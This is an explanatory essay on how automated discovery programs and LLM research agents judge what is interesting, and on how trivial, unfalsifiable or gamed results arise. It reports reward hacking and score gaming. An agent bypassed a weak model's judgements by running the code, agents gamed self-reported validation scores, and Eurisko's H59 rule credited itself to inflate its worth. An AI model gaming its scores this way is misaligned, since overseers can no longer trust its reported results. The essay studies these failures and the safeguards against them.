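# Steering automated research agents toward interesting results rather than trivial or gamed output

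## What can go wrong when a machine chooses what to find out?

A conjecture-making program writes down conjectures, which are mathematical statements that appear to be true but that nobody has yet proved. It usually starts with a stock of examples, such as graphs (networks of points joined by lines), and a list of quantities it can compute for each example. It combines the quantities into a candidate statement, for instance that one quantity never exceeds another, checks the candidate against the stock, and discards it if it finds a single counterexample. A candidate that survives goes to a mathematician or to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) surveyed five such programs, from Douglas Lenat's AM of 1976 to their own HR of 1997.

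A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes proofs, and reports its findings with little human direction. Current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a typical run, the agent reads earlier work, writes code, runs an experiment, reads the output and revises the code. Several agents can also work in parallel. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents that shared findings on a forum. Each agent cost about $22 per hour to run.

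Both kinds of system produce candidates faster than people can read them. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, concludes that selection becomes the bottleneck once generation is easy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same point about experiments, where the bottleneck could become evaluating results rather than coming up with ideas. Colton and colleagues point out that a program must often estimate a statement's worth as soon as it appears, though its true worth may only become clear much later. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which could easily have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had not been so hard to prove.

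An interestingness measure is a rule or formula that estimates how worthwhile a concept, conjecture or finding is. With a poor measure, or none, a machine can produce a lot of output that is correct in form but useless.

### Trivial, unfalsifiable and gamed results

A trivial result is true but uninformative. Colton and colleagues give the example that x is at most x + 1, where x is any invariant of a graph. An invariant is a number that does not depend on how someone draws or writes down the graph, such as the number of edges. The statement has no counterexample, so checking it against stored examples will never remove it, however many there are. Logic supplies endless similar statements, such as that a thing has a property exactly when it does not lack it. Other statements are trivial only because of what the reader already knows. If a program has reported that x is at most y, then reporting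 that x is at most y + 3 is correct but adds nothing.

Experiments can be uninformative in much the same way. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent working without human guidance built a test for AI systems. Claude Opus 5, an outside model, scored 98 out of 100 on it, so the test gives little information about what strong models cannot do.

A result is unfalsifiable if it is worded so that no observation could count against it, as in "This training method can help in some settings." If the method fails on one model, its defender can reply that this model was not one of those settings, and can say the same after fifty failures. A typical mathematical conjecture does not have this weakness, because it covers every graph or every number and a single exception refutes it. Experimental claims normally allow exceptions, which is reasonable but also makes it possible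 to state claims that have no content. Colton and colleagues observe that a relation which holds for 90% of the data would be noteworthy in the physical sciences and probably uninteresting in pure mathematics.

To remove that leeway, whoever makes a claim has to name the method, the models, the measurement and the size of the expected effect, and say what result would show the claim to be wrong. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) is a good example. Its hypothesis is that the successful strategies of machine learning agents have short descriptions. That is rather loose by itself, so the paper derives a testable prediction from it. If an agent's gain comes from quirks of the data it used to check its work, a second agent that receives only a short description of the strategy, and never sees those data, should fail to reproduce the gain. If the second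 agent had reproduced it, that would have counted against the hypothesis.

A gamed result has a high score but no substance. For example, a researcher could train the same model forty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. Even if none of the forty models is really better than the others, their scores will vary because any test has a finite number of questions, and the researcher can report the highest score.

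A short calculation shows how large the resulting illusion can be. Suppose every model has the same true accuracy μ, and each measured score equals μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ. The expected value of the highest of K scores then exceeds μ by up to τ√(2 ln K). For K = 40, the factor √(2 ln K) is about 2.7. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a critique of comparisons between programs that select machine learning models automatically, applies this to a typical test of 6,000 items and an average accuracy of about 75%. The standard error of one score is then about 0.56 percentage points, which would put the inflation at about 1.5 points. The paper explains that this figure is too high, because all forty models are tested on the same items and so share part of the error. Even so, a half-point improvement picked out of forty attempts could easily be luck, even if nobody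 falsified any numbers.

### Proxies, hill-climbing and held-out tests

People can seldom measure directly what they want from research, so they measure a proxy, which is something they expect to correlate with it. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) writes q for the true quality of a piece of work and e for the score that the system optimises. In practice nobody can compute q, and e can differ greatly from it.

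Reward hacking means raising a score without serving its purpose. An agent whose task is to write problems that AI systems fail to solve can get a perfect score by writing impossible problems, as Li and colleagues note, but those problems are worthless. Agents also hack rewards unprompted. In one exercise on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, Anthropic found an agent that ignored the weaker model's judgements of some code and ran the code to get the right answers.

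Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score. It is a legitimate practice and common in ordinary machine learning. But the score determines which changes are kept, so any flaws in it also shape the final method.

The usual protection is a held-out test, a set of data or tasks that the agent does not have, used to check whether a gain is real. In the textbook procedure, a researcher trains models on one set of data, compares them on a second, the validation set, and uses the held-out test once, at the end. The protection weakens each time the agent receives a result from the test. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

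*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents for machine learning research, cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made up of machine learning competitions. The agents in those experiments chose their final entries by validation score, but they would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen by the hidden test score. The paper attributes the difference partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and partly to the same validation data being used both to improve entries and to choose the final one.

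Many research outputs have no natural numerical score. A common solution is an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade or rank outputs. Gangloff, for instance, had one rate how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem. The grade is still a proxy, and a somewhat noisy one. Akhbari lists LLM judges among the evaluators whose scores vary noticeably from one run to the next. An agent that can resubmit the same report until it gets a good grade is in the same position as the researcher with forty seeds.

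### Guiding a search and judging its output

Somebody can apply a measure of worth after the machine has produced its candidates without regard to it, to decide which to read, or the machine can use the scores during the search to decide what to try next. Colton and colleagues describe a natural drift from the first use to the second. In HR, a measure of complexity was at first used only to hide complicated results from the user. Later versions used it to choose which results to build on, and later still to set the limits of the search.

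A program needs guidance because the number of possible statements is enormous, and exploring them blindly means spending nearly all its time on worthless ones. But using a measure of interestingness to guide the search is riskier than using it only to judge the results, because the search will favour statements that exploit the measure's flaws as well as ones that are interesting.

Suppose a measure scores one candidate in a thousand much higher than it deserves. A person who applies the measure to twenty finished results has about a 2% chance of meeting such a candidate, while a search through 100,000 candidates will meet about a hundred. Those will rank at the top, and a search that builds on its best results will produce variations of them. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the winner owes its place to an error in the score. Akhbari calls the resulting loss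 an "overfitting tax." Spreading the candidates over many rounds need not help, because the effect depends on their total number.

Economists and computer scientists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the harm depends on how often the real goal takes extreme values compared with how often the error in the measure does. When extreme values of the goal are more common, the top scorers are mostly good, and optimising the measure remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, so that pushing the score higher lowers the expected value of the goal. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and researchers can seldom know in advance which case applies to a new problem.

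Experiments suggest that guiding agents with a score can work well under the right conditions. Bertran and colleagues ran agents on eight machine learning datasets with a neutral instruction and showed them only their models' scores. Performance on validation and held-out data stayed close. The researchers then gave the agents access to the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". In 38 of 102 checkpoints from these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Because the researchers changed the instruction and the access together, and for several tasks also made the validation data smaller or noisier, the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes. It does show that the same agents can produce sound or inflated results, depending on their instructions and what they can access.

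A measure used to judge results therefore must not guide the search. Li and colleagues applied this rule to an agent that builds tests for AI systems. The agent revised its test using the scores of some systems, while the researchers ran other systems on the same test and never gave the agent those scores. If a test had become hard only for the systems whose scores the agent saw, the other systems' scores would have shown it.

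### Why alignment research raises the stakes

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. It includes work against deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). In automated alignment research, AI agents do this work. Anthropic presents it as a possible way for safety research to keep up with rapidly improving models.

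Some alignment problems have ready-made proxies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) names two public benchmarks, MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. Other problems, such as how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, have no ready-made proxy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks hard to supervise because they lack clear criteria for success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

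A dull theorem wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, and a false conjecture does little damage because a counterexample refutes it. A wrong finding in alignment can do more harm because it may become part of the case for releasing an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot test an advanced system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they must rely on proxies and judge how informative those are. In most sciences later work corrects mistaken judgements, as when physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, after decades of belief in it. With AI, an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

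Empty findings can also do harm because people add them up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is safe. Together they look reassuring if treated as independent, but they are worth far less if all ten rest on one unexamined assumption. Unfalsifiable findings are a particular problem because no later experiment will contradict them and give people a reason to discard them.

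How far this worry extends is disputed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* argues that the danger lies mainly in tasks that depend on open-ended human judgement, and that it is smaller where a benchmark chosen in advance decides whether a remedy works. That seems right, but the argument relies heavily on the benchmark, which is a proxy that the agents will be trying to beat.

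Colton and colleagues advised designers of mathematical programs to set a definite task where possible and to base their measures of interest on it. A research agent's task is whatever its instructions say. An agent told to raise a number may do so by luck or by reward hacking, and one told to find something interesting may return a truism or a claim too vague to test. What must a research goal contain so that an agent has to learn something to meet it?

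## What did AM and Eurisko achieve with hand-written rules about what is interesting?

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the oldest of the five programs in the survey by Colton and colleagues, as a doctoral student at Stanford University. He wanted to see whether a computer could develop elementary mathematics by following rules of thumb about which ideas deserve attention. The program had no goal to meet. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, calls these rules heuristics. He drew them from the writings of mathematicians and his own training, and the finished program had 242 of them.

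### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, but no concept of number. It could not prove anything. Each concept was a form with 25 fields, which Lenat called facets, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. Most of the fields were blank at the start, and all the program did was choose a field and try to fill it in. In doing so it created new concepts, each with its own blank fields.

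AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of equal sets, with the most promising at the top. It took the top task, gathered the heuristics that applied to it and ran them. Some heuristics carried out the task, while others defined a new concept or added tasks to the agenda. A heuristic that added a task had to supply reasons for it, each with a number. Colton and colleagues explain that AM combined these numbers into a priority using a weighted sum, and also took into account the number of reasons. Reasons for thinking the concept interesting counted for more than reasons for choosing a particular field or action. The agenda could hold up to 4,000 tasks, and AM spent much of its time working out which to do first.

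AM moved from sets to numbers by weakening its test for whether two sets are equal. When it tried the test on examples, it found very few equal pairs. Under one of its heuristics, if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version might be more interesting. The weaker test checked whether two sets have the same length, which is a rudimentary form of the idea of number.

After AM had found multiplication, two more heuristics led it to the prime numbers. One was to consider the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns its divisors, which for 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The other was to take any function f from a set A to an ordered set B and look at the members of A that f sends to the extremes of B. When f gives the divisors of a number and AM orders the lists of divisors by length, the numbers with the shortest lists are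 the primes. The numbers with the longest lists have unusually many divisors, and AM proposed investigating those too.

### Inherited interest

AM had 43 heuristics for rating how interesting a concept was, several of which Colton and colleagues paraphrase. A concept becomes more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way. It is interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting concept, and dull if AM has found few examples after several attempts. A function made by combining two others is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither of them has.

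That rule about related concepts passes on a rating from elsewhere and measures nothing in the concept itself. Of the 43 rules, 33 pass on ratings from elsewhere. Some of the rules form a circle. One makes a concept interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it, and another makes a conjecture interesting if it is about a very interesting concept. A concept's high rating could therefore help sustain itself without new evidence.

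AM's ratings of interest came partly from the ten other rules and partly from the worth values that concepts had at the start. The user could also raise a concept's rating by naming it, because AM treated a name as a sign of interest. The rules then spread the rating to related concepts and conjectures, so the theory would develop around whatever the user had picked out.

It is less clear how much users steered the program. Colton and colleagues quote Lenat's remark that only a human developer had brought the best examples to full fruition. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment of the program, the remark refers to a couple of very good concepts that AM came up with but could not develop well, so Lenat worked on them by hand. The same chapter says that every discovery it reports came from "totally unguided runs", and that a user who guided AM as well as possible could speed it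 up by a factor of two or three. If that is right, Lenat's main contribution during this stage was to recognise which concepts deserved more work.

Lenat also changed the ratings to see how much AM depended on them. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse. It withstood most small changes to the ranking of tasks, but some changes crippled it. He could not test AM without its heuristics, because they produced the candidate ideas as well as rating them, and removing them would have left the program with nothing to do. His experiments therefore do not show how much of AM's performance came from choosing among ideas and how much came from producing them.

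### What AM found

AM rediscovered the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes. It also conjectured, but did not prove, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

*Evaluating AM* reports that AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might at least have considered them. About two dozen were significant. The remaining sixty or seventy were, in his words, "real losers". One was a function that checks whether its first two inputs are equal and then inserts the answer, True or False, into its third input. AM also took the operation that combines functions and combined it with itself, then did the same to the result. This produced an operation that needs five other operations as inputs and has almost no use.

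AM's ratings agreed well with Lenat's verdicts. On average, the program had worked on 1.5 tasks for each concept he judged a loser and about twice as many for each winner, and all but two of the losers ended up with far lower worth. Some agreement is to be expected, because Lenat wrote the rules that produced the ratings. The agreement shows that he had put his taste into the program, but not whether other mathematicians would have shared it.

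Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the class of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. AM noticed a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat developed a small theory about them before learning that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. The other was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture. Adding two angles, each measuring 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees, can give a total within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees.

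Lenat's accounts differ on whether any of this was new to mathematics. In his thesis, he says that AM discovered no "new-to-Mankind" mathematics purely on its own, though it had inspired a couple of new results. *Evaluating AM* counts a couple of AM's own ideas as new to humankind, but elsewhere calls the amount of new mathematics minuscule. The thesis's more modest claim seems safer to rely on.

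### The dispute over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research consisted of building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and used AM as their example. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". According to Colton and colleagues, Ritchie and Hanna also questioned how accurately Lenat had described his work.

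Lenat himself supported part of their case. The thesis lists the heuristics as separate rules, but *Evaluating AM* concedes that the program often combined several of them in large pieces of code. This made it hard for Lenat to record what each heuristic contributed, as he would have liked to do, and readers of the list could not tell which rules produced AM's results. Graffiti, a later program, is much easier to examine because its main filter is a single explicit rule. Lenat agreed with the call for clearer reporting but maintained that AM's basic procedure was as he had described it and that the complicated parts were in some of the rules.

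Lenat and Brown published a longer answer, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly after the critique in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. They asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resides, and gave a central role to the way AM represented them. Lenat's 1983 paper about AM's successor, *EURISKO*, sets out this explanation in detail.

AM defined concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for example, tested whether something was a set whose members were all sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" in that program to get a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas have very short Lisp definitions, and small changes to one short definition often produce another useful one. On this account, AM was really exploring "the space of 'small Lisp predicates'",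 where a predicate is a test that returns true or false. Lenat wrote that this view made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

The explanation also fits how AM ran out of worthwhile new concepts. As it built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them seldom produced anything useful. AM also had fewer and fewer specific heuristics for its newer concepts, so it had to work on numbers with rules meant for objects in general.

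If Lenat is right, the interestingness rules deserve less credit than AM's results suggest. When many of the candidates are good, even a mediocre rule for choosing among them will look successful, so the 130 acceptable concepts may be due more to Lisp than to the ratings. But his explanation is hard to test, because he derived his list of what makes a field suitable for such programs from his experience with AM and Eurisko and then used it to explain how both had behaved, which he admitted was circular.

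### How Eurisko rewrote its own rules

Lenat at first blamed AM's failure on a lack of new heuristics, so he began work on Eurisko, a program that could invent them. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes its cycle. Like AM, Eurisko gathers examples, looks for patterns, forms hypotheses and defines new concepts. Occasionally it also turns its experience into new heuristics, and more rarely it changes how it represents its knowledge.

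At first, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, both large blocks of code, some more than a page long. Nearly every change to a block made it useless or worse. Over six years Lenat broke the blocks up into small fields with specific purposes, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A good proportion of changes then produced workable rules. Eurisko treated every heuristic as a concept like any other, with a worth from 0 to 1,000, so heuristics could examine and modify other heuristics.

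In one case, Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times, so another rule recommended generalising it. Eurisko changed an AND to an OR in the conditions that check whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this first check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It applied each new rule only with some probability and tracked how the rule performed. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of one other.

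Eurisko made modest gains in mathematics. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another thousand concepts, 200 of which were interesting according to both its own ratings and later human inspection. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the fields where AM had stalled.

### The self-crediting rule

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached nearly the maximum worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

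Eurisko rated heuristics partly by a record of what they had helped to produce, and the heuristics could edit that record. One heuristic, H59, raised its own rating without finding anything, an early case of reward hacking. Nobody had designed it to do this. Eurisko generated many variations of its heuristics and favoured those with high ratings, so a heuristic that could change its own rating had an advantage over those that needed to produce results.

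Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, so they could have altered any safeguard that Lenat wrote into it. A better definition of worth would therefore not have been enough to solve the problem. Lenat solved it by keeping a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

### A test that Lenat did not judge

Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts describing the game. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.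 It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Lenat had a large part in the first win. The journalist George Johnson writes that Eurisko discovered its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat reports that the program ran for about 1,300 hours, and that after every twelve hours or so he removed the heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

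The winning designs depended heavily on loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight on as before. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design, but saw no problem because the aim was to win the tournament. If he had wanted to learn how to build better warships, the same fleet would have been a gamed result.

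The tournament gave Eurisko a definite measure of success that Lenat did not control, which AM never had. That measure was victory in battle, so the result is evidence that searching with a simulator and a human editor is powerful, but it is little evidence about whether Lenat's rules could recognise interesting mathematics.

In mathematics, Lenat wrote the rules, was the programs' main user and judged their output. He knew that if AM missed a discovery, he could add a heuristic that would lead to it, and AM would then appear to find by general methods what he had in effect written in. *Evaluating AM* says he should avoid this even if it means giving up a discovery, and treats a missing rule as a real oversight only if it is general and leads to many interesting results. It also warns that he might have unintentionally encoded a path to a known result. Finding the primes is therefore weak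 evidence for AM's rules, since Lenat already knew about them. AM also found the numbers with unusually many divisors, which he did not know about, and this is better evidence, although it is only one case.

Other researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up on his work. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had not fulfilled its promise, but he credited Lenat with trying to explain and fix its problems, which he considered unusual in a field that tended to abandon projects after a few good examples.

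To show that AM's rules recognised interesting mathematics, someone other than Lenat would have had to rate its concepts without knowing the program's scores, and compare them with concepts generated the same way but chosen at random. The H59 story also comes only from Lenat, but it needs less support. He had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in his own program, and one case is enough to show that a search can produce a rule that inflates its own score.

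## How did later programs filter out trivial conjectures?

Lenat wrote rules for AM to pick out promising ideas. Other researchers took on the more modest task of writing rules to recognise and discard worthless statements. The logician Hao Wang made the first attempt in the late 1950s, well before AM.

Wang's best-known program proved all the theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. He then asked whether a machine could also choose which theorems to prove. His Program II generated statements in propositional logic, which studies how words such as "and" and "if" combine sentences. Each statement had the form "if P then Q" or "P and Q", where P and Q were short formulas. Larson, in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making*, describes two "principles of triviality" that Wang gave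 the program. It discarded a statement if P or Q was a theorem by itself, or if P and Q were the same. It then tested the remaining statements for truth, which a computer can always do in propositional logic.

About 14,000 statements passed the triviality tests, and 1,000 of them were theorems. One of these theorems is that if P, Q and R all hold, then "P implies R" holds exactly when P does. Wang published several dozen of the theorems but did not call any of them interesting. The program produced so much output in a few hours that he had "not even attempted to analyze the mass of data obtained". He suggested that a better sign of depth would be a short formula with only long proofs, but Program II did not use this idea.

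Wang's tests applied the same standard to every statement, however little it added to the theorems already found.

### Graffiti's three filters

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, created Graffiti in the mid-1980s. The program proposes inequalities between graph invariants, which it can combine using operations such as addition and multiplication. The first version produced thousands of statements, and Fajtlowicz wrote that more than half of the program consisted of rules for deleting the trivial and uninteresting ones.

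One of those rules, the Beagle heuristic, rejects an inequality if its two sides are too close together in the tree Graffiti uses to arrange its expressions. This removes statements such as "x is at most x + 1". But Beagle checks only how closely the expressions are related, so it can also reject a useful inequality between two similar expressions.

Graffiti's Echo heuristic applies when the user wants conjectures about a special class of graphs, such as regular graphs, in which every point has the same number of lines. If a conjecture also holds for all the stored graphs outside the class, it probably doesn't depend on regularity, so Echo rejects it. Colton and colleagues explain that Graffiti would otherwise repeat its general conjectures for every class the user asked about.

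Fajtlowicz added the Dalmatian heuristic to Graffiti in the early 1990s, and it took over most of the filtering that Beagle had done. It keeps a new bound only if, for at least one stored graph, the bound is tighter than every bound Graffiti has already stored.

### The Dalmatian heuristic in numbers

Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, wrote a new program around this heuristic and stated it as two tests. Suppose the program wants upper bounds for an invariant α and has already stored the bounds u₁, …, uᵣ. A new candidate u must pass both tests:

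- Truth: α(O) ≤ u(O) for every stored object O.
- Significance: u(O) < min{u₁(O), …, uᵣ(O)} for at least one stored object O.

The following example has three stored graphs and two stored bounds, A and B.

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target invariant | 4 | 5 | 7 | |
| Stored bound A | 5 | 7 | 9 | |
| Stored bound B | 6 | 6 | 8 | |
| Best stored value | 5 | 6 | 8 | |
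| Candidate C | 7 | 5 | 9 | Keep: beats 6 on graph 2 |
| Candidate D | 6 | 8 | 10 | Drop: never beats the best value |
| Candidate E | 4 | 4 | 7 | Drop: false on graph 2 |

Candidate C is a poor bound on graphs 1 and 3, but it is kept because it gives the best bound on graph 2. Candidate D is true on all three graphs, but its values are those of A plus 1, so it is the kind of trivial statement that Beagle was meant to catch. The Dalmatian heuristic rejects it without a rule about adding constants, because A is always better. Candidate E would be very tight if it were true, but it gives 4 on graph 2, where the target is 5.

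With C in the store, the best values are 5, 5 and 8. Suppose the program then finds another bound, F, with the values 4, 6 and 7. F is true on all three graphs and beats the best values on graphs 1 and 3. The program rechecks the older bounds and removes A and B because they are no longer the best on any graph. Larson notes that Graffiti can move such bounds to a second list and reconsider them if a counterexample later refutes the bound that replaced them.

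C and F together give 4, 5 and 7, which are exactly the target values. The run can stop there, because any bound that improved on them would fall below the true value on some graph and fail the truth test.

The removal step also limits how many bounds the program can store. A bound stays only if it is strictly better than all the others on at least one stored graph. Only one bound can be strictly best on each graph, so an invariant can't have more upper bounds than there are stored graphs. A, B and C had already reached that limit.

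Fajtlowicz's guiding idea, which he called the principle of the strongest conjecture, was that a program should propose the strongest statement that no known example refutes. The principle needs few heuristics. Larson counts four in Graffiti, including the truth test, compared with 242 in AM. None of the four is specific to graph theory, and Fajtlowicz also used Graffiti to make conjectures in number theory, geometry and chemistry.

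### How counterexamples improve the output

A set of bounds can match every stored object and still be wrong. Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate their program with a search for lower bounds on the number of primes up to x, starting with only two numbers, 5 and 16. The ninth candidate adds the number of different primes that divide x to the number of divisors of x. This gives 1 + 2 = 3 for 5 and 1 + 5 = 6 for 16, which are the exact prime counts, so the program stops. But the conjecture fails for 12, which has two different prime factors and six divisors. The formula gives 8, and there are only five primes up to 12.

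If someone adds 12 to the stored numbers, the program has to drop the formula and look for one that fits all three. Each counterexample permanently rules out some bounds and gives the program a new case where a bound can be useful. Graffiti stored only graphs that had refuted an earlier conjecture, so its database stayed small and every graph in it was informative.

Larson and Van Cleemput followed this process for the domination number of a graph, which is the size of the smallest set of points such that every other point has a line to one of them. Their first run ended with four graphs and one conjecture, that the domination number is at most the matching number (the largest number of lines that share no endpoints). The conjecture was true but already known. They removed the matching number from the program's list and got three conjectures, two of which they knew to be true. The mathematician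 Ryan Pepper refuted the third with a graph of 24 points. After they added his graph, the program produced fourteen new conjectures. Stephen Hedetniemi, an expert on domination, refuted four of them with a graph of 201 points.

The program itself searched for counterexamples by checking all small graphs, but it could not have found either of these two that way, because there are already more than 12 million graphs with 10 points. The later conjectures were better partly because specialists had refuted the earlier ones.

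### Graffiti's record

Graffiti's best-known result is conjecture 2 in *Written on the Wall*, the list of conjectures that Fajtlowicz circulated among mathematicians. The conjecture is that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. In a path of four points, the average distance is about 1.7 and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in one of the first papers published about a computer-generated conjecture. By 2000, Colton and colleagues had counted more than 60 papers on Graffiti's conjectures.

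However, Graffiti made Conjecture 2 before Fajtlowicz added the Dalmatian heuristic, so the heuristic was not responsible for it. Larson and Van Cleemput point out that the later version could have found it too, and that another program based on the heuristic did. Conjecture 747, that the average distance is at most half the bipartite number, is better evidence because it came from the Dalmatian version. The bipartite number is the size of the largest set of points that splits into two groups with no lines inside either group. Neither group can have more points than the independence number, so the conjecture implies Chung's theorem. Pierre Hansen and collaborators later proved the conjecture.

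The 60 papers also reflect Fajtlowicz's own judgement. He left out conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to mathematicians who might be interested. The papers show that he and the program together produced problems worth working on, but not how good the program's unedited output was.

### TxGraffiti and AutoGraphForge

Randy Davila has developed TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, since 2016. Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*, describes a table with a few hundred carefully chosen graphs as rows and their invariants as columns. Graffiti tried out one expression after another, whereas TxGraffiti calculates the best bound of a given form. To bound α by a straight-line function of another invariant x, it chooses the numbers m and b that

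minimise Σ (mxᵢ + b − αᵢ), subject to αᵢ ≤ mxᵢ + b for every graph i.

This gives a line that never falls below the data and has the smallest total gap above them. The program repeats the calculation for every other invariant and for various classes of graphs, and often produces dozens or hundreds of candidates for one target.

It then sorts the candidates by touch number, the number of graphs on which a bound is exact. A version of the Dalmatian heuristic goes down the list once and keeps each bound that is exact on some graph where no earlier bound was. It also keeps bounds that are exact on the same graphs as one it has accepted, as alternative descriptions. In the worked example, it would keep F and C but never A or B, which are not exact on any graph. Another rule, called Theo, removes a conjecture about a narrow class of graphs if the same inequality appears for a broader one.

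In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti*, Davila (2024) lists eight of the program's conjectures that led to papers. One is that in connected cubic graphs, where exactly three lines meet at every point, the independence number is at most the matching number. Davila kept this conjecture to himself for many months because he thought it must be well known. When he showed it to collaborators, it turned out to be new, and they proved it for all regular graphs. Experts too can misjudge which conjectures are trivial, and Davila nearly missed a publishable theorem as a result.

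These filters depend on exact data. Davila warns that one wrongly computed value can create a false counterexample or make a bound look exact when it is not, and noisy experimental measurements would cause the same errors. The method is not limited to graphs. *SCALAR* (2026), for example, applies TxGraffiti to quantum circuits.

Trivial conjectures can remain even with a larger database. *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) builds on TxGraffiti and adds a list of 559 known relations. It uses a linear program to check whether these relations imply a new inequality. For example, if a quantity is at most a and also at most b, it is at most their average. This check can prove that a bound adds nothing on any graph, whereas the Dalmatian heuristic can only show that it adds nothing on the stored graphs. The system then tests each surviving conjecture against 348,207 graphs and searches for further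 counterexamples.

After these steps, 6,522 conjectures remained. The limit on the number of bounds helps little at this scale because it applies separately to each target invariant. With 45 targets and at least 2,860 graphs in the table used for making conjectures, the limit would allow more than 128,000 upper bounds.

Pastorek examined the 100 survivors with the highest touch numbers. An automatic check found that 49 were known results, two followed from stronger conjectures on the list, and one contained a condition that made no difference. It classed the other 48 as promising, meaning only that nobody had shown them to be trivial or false. Checking the conjectures by hand, he found many that were true but trivial, or that merely reflected a definition. One was that a graph whose radius is at most some number k is connected, which is true by definition because the radius is only defined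 for connected graphs. He proved two of the conjectures himself and says neither is a deep new theorem.

### Filters for language models

Language models can write conjectures in many areas of mathematics, including ones with no numerical invariants to compare. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean, and asked for as many variations on the theorems as possible. The program then used Lean to filter the results. Lean's `exact?` command searches for an existing theorem that immediately proves a statement, and the program also used it to compare each statement with earlier conjectures. The `aesop` command tries to prove the statement automatically with simple steps.

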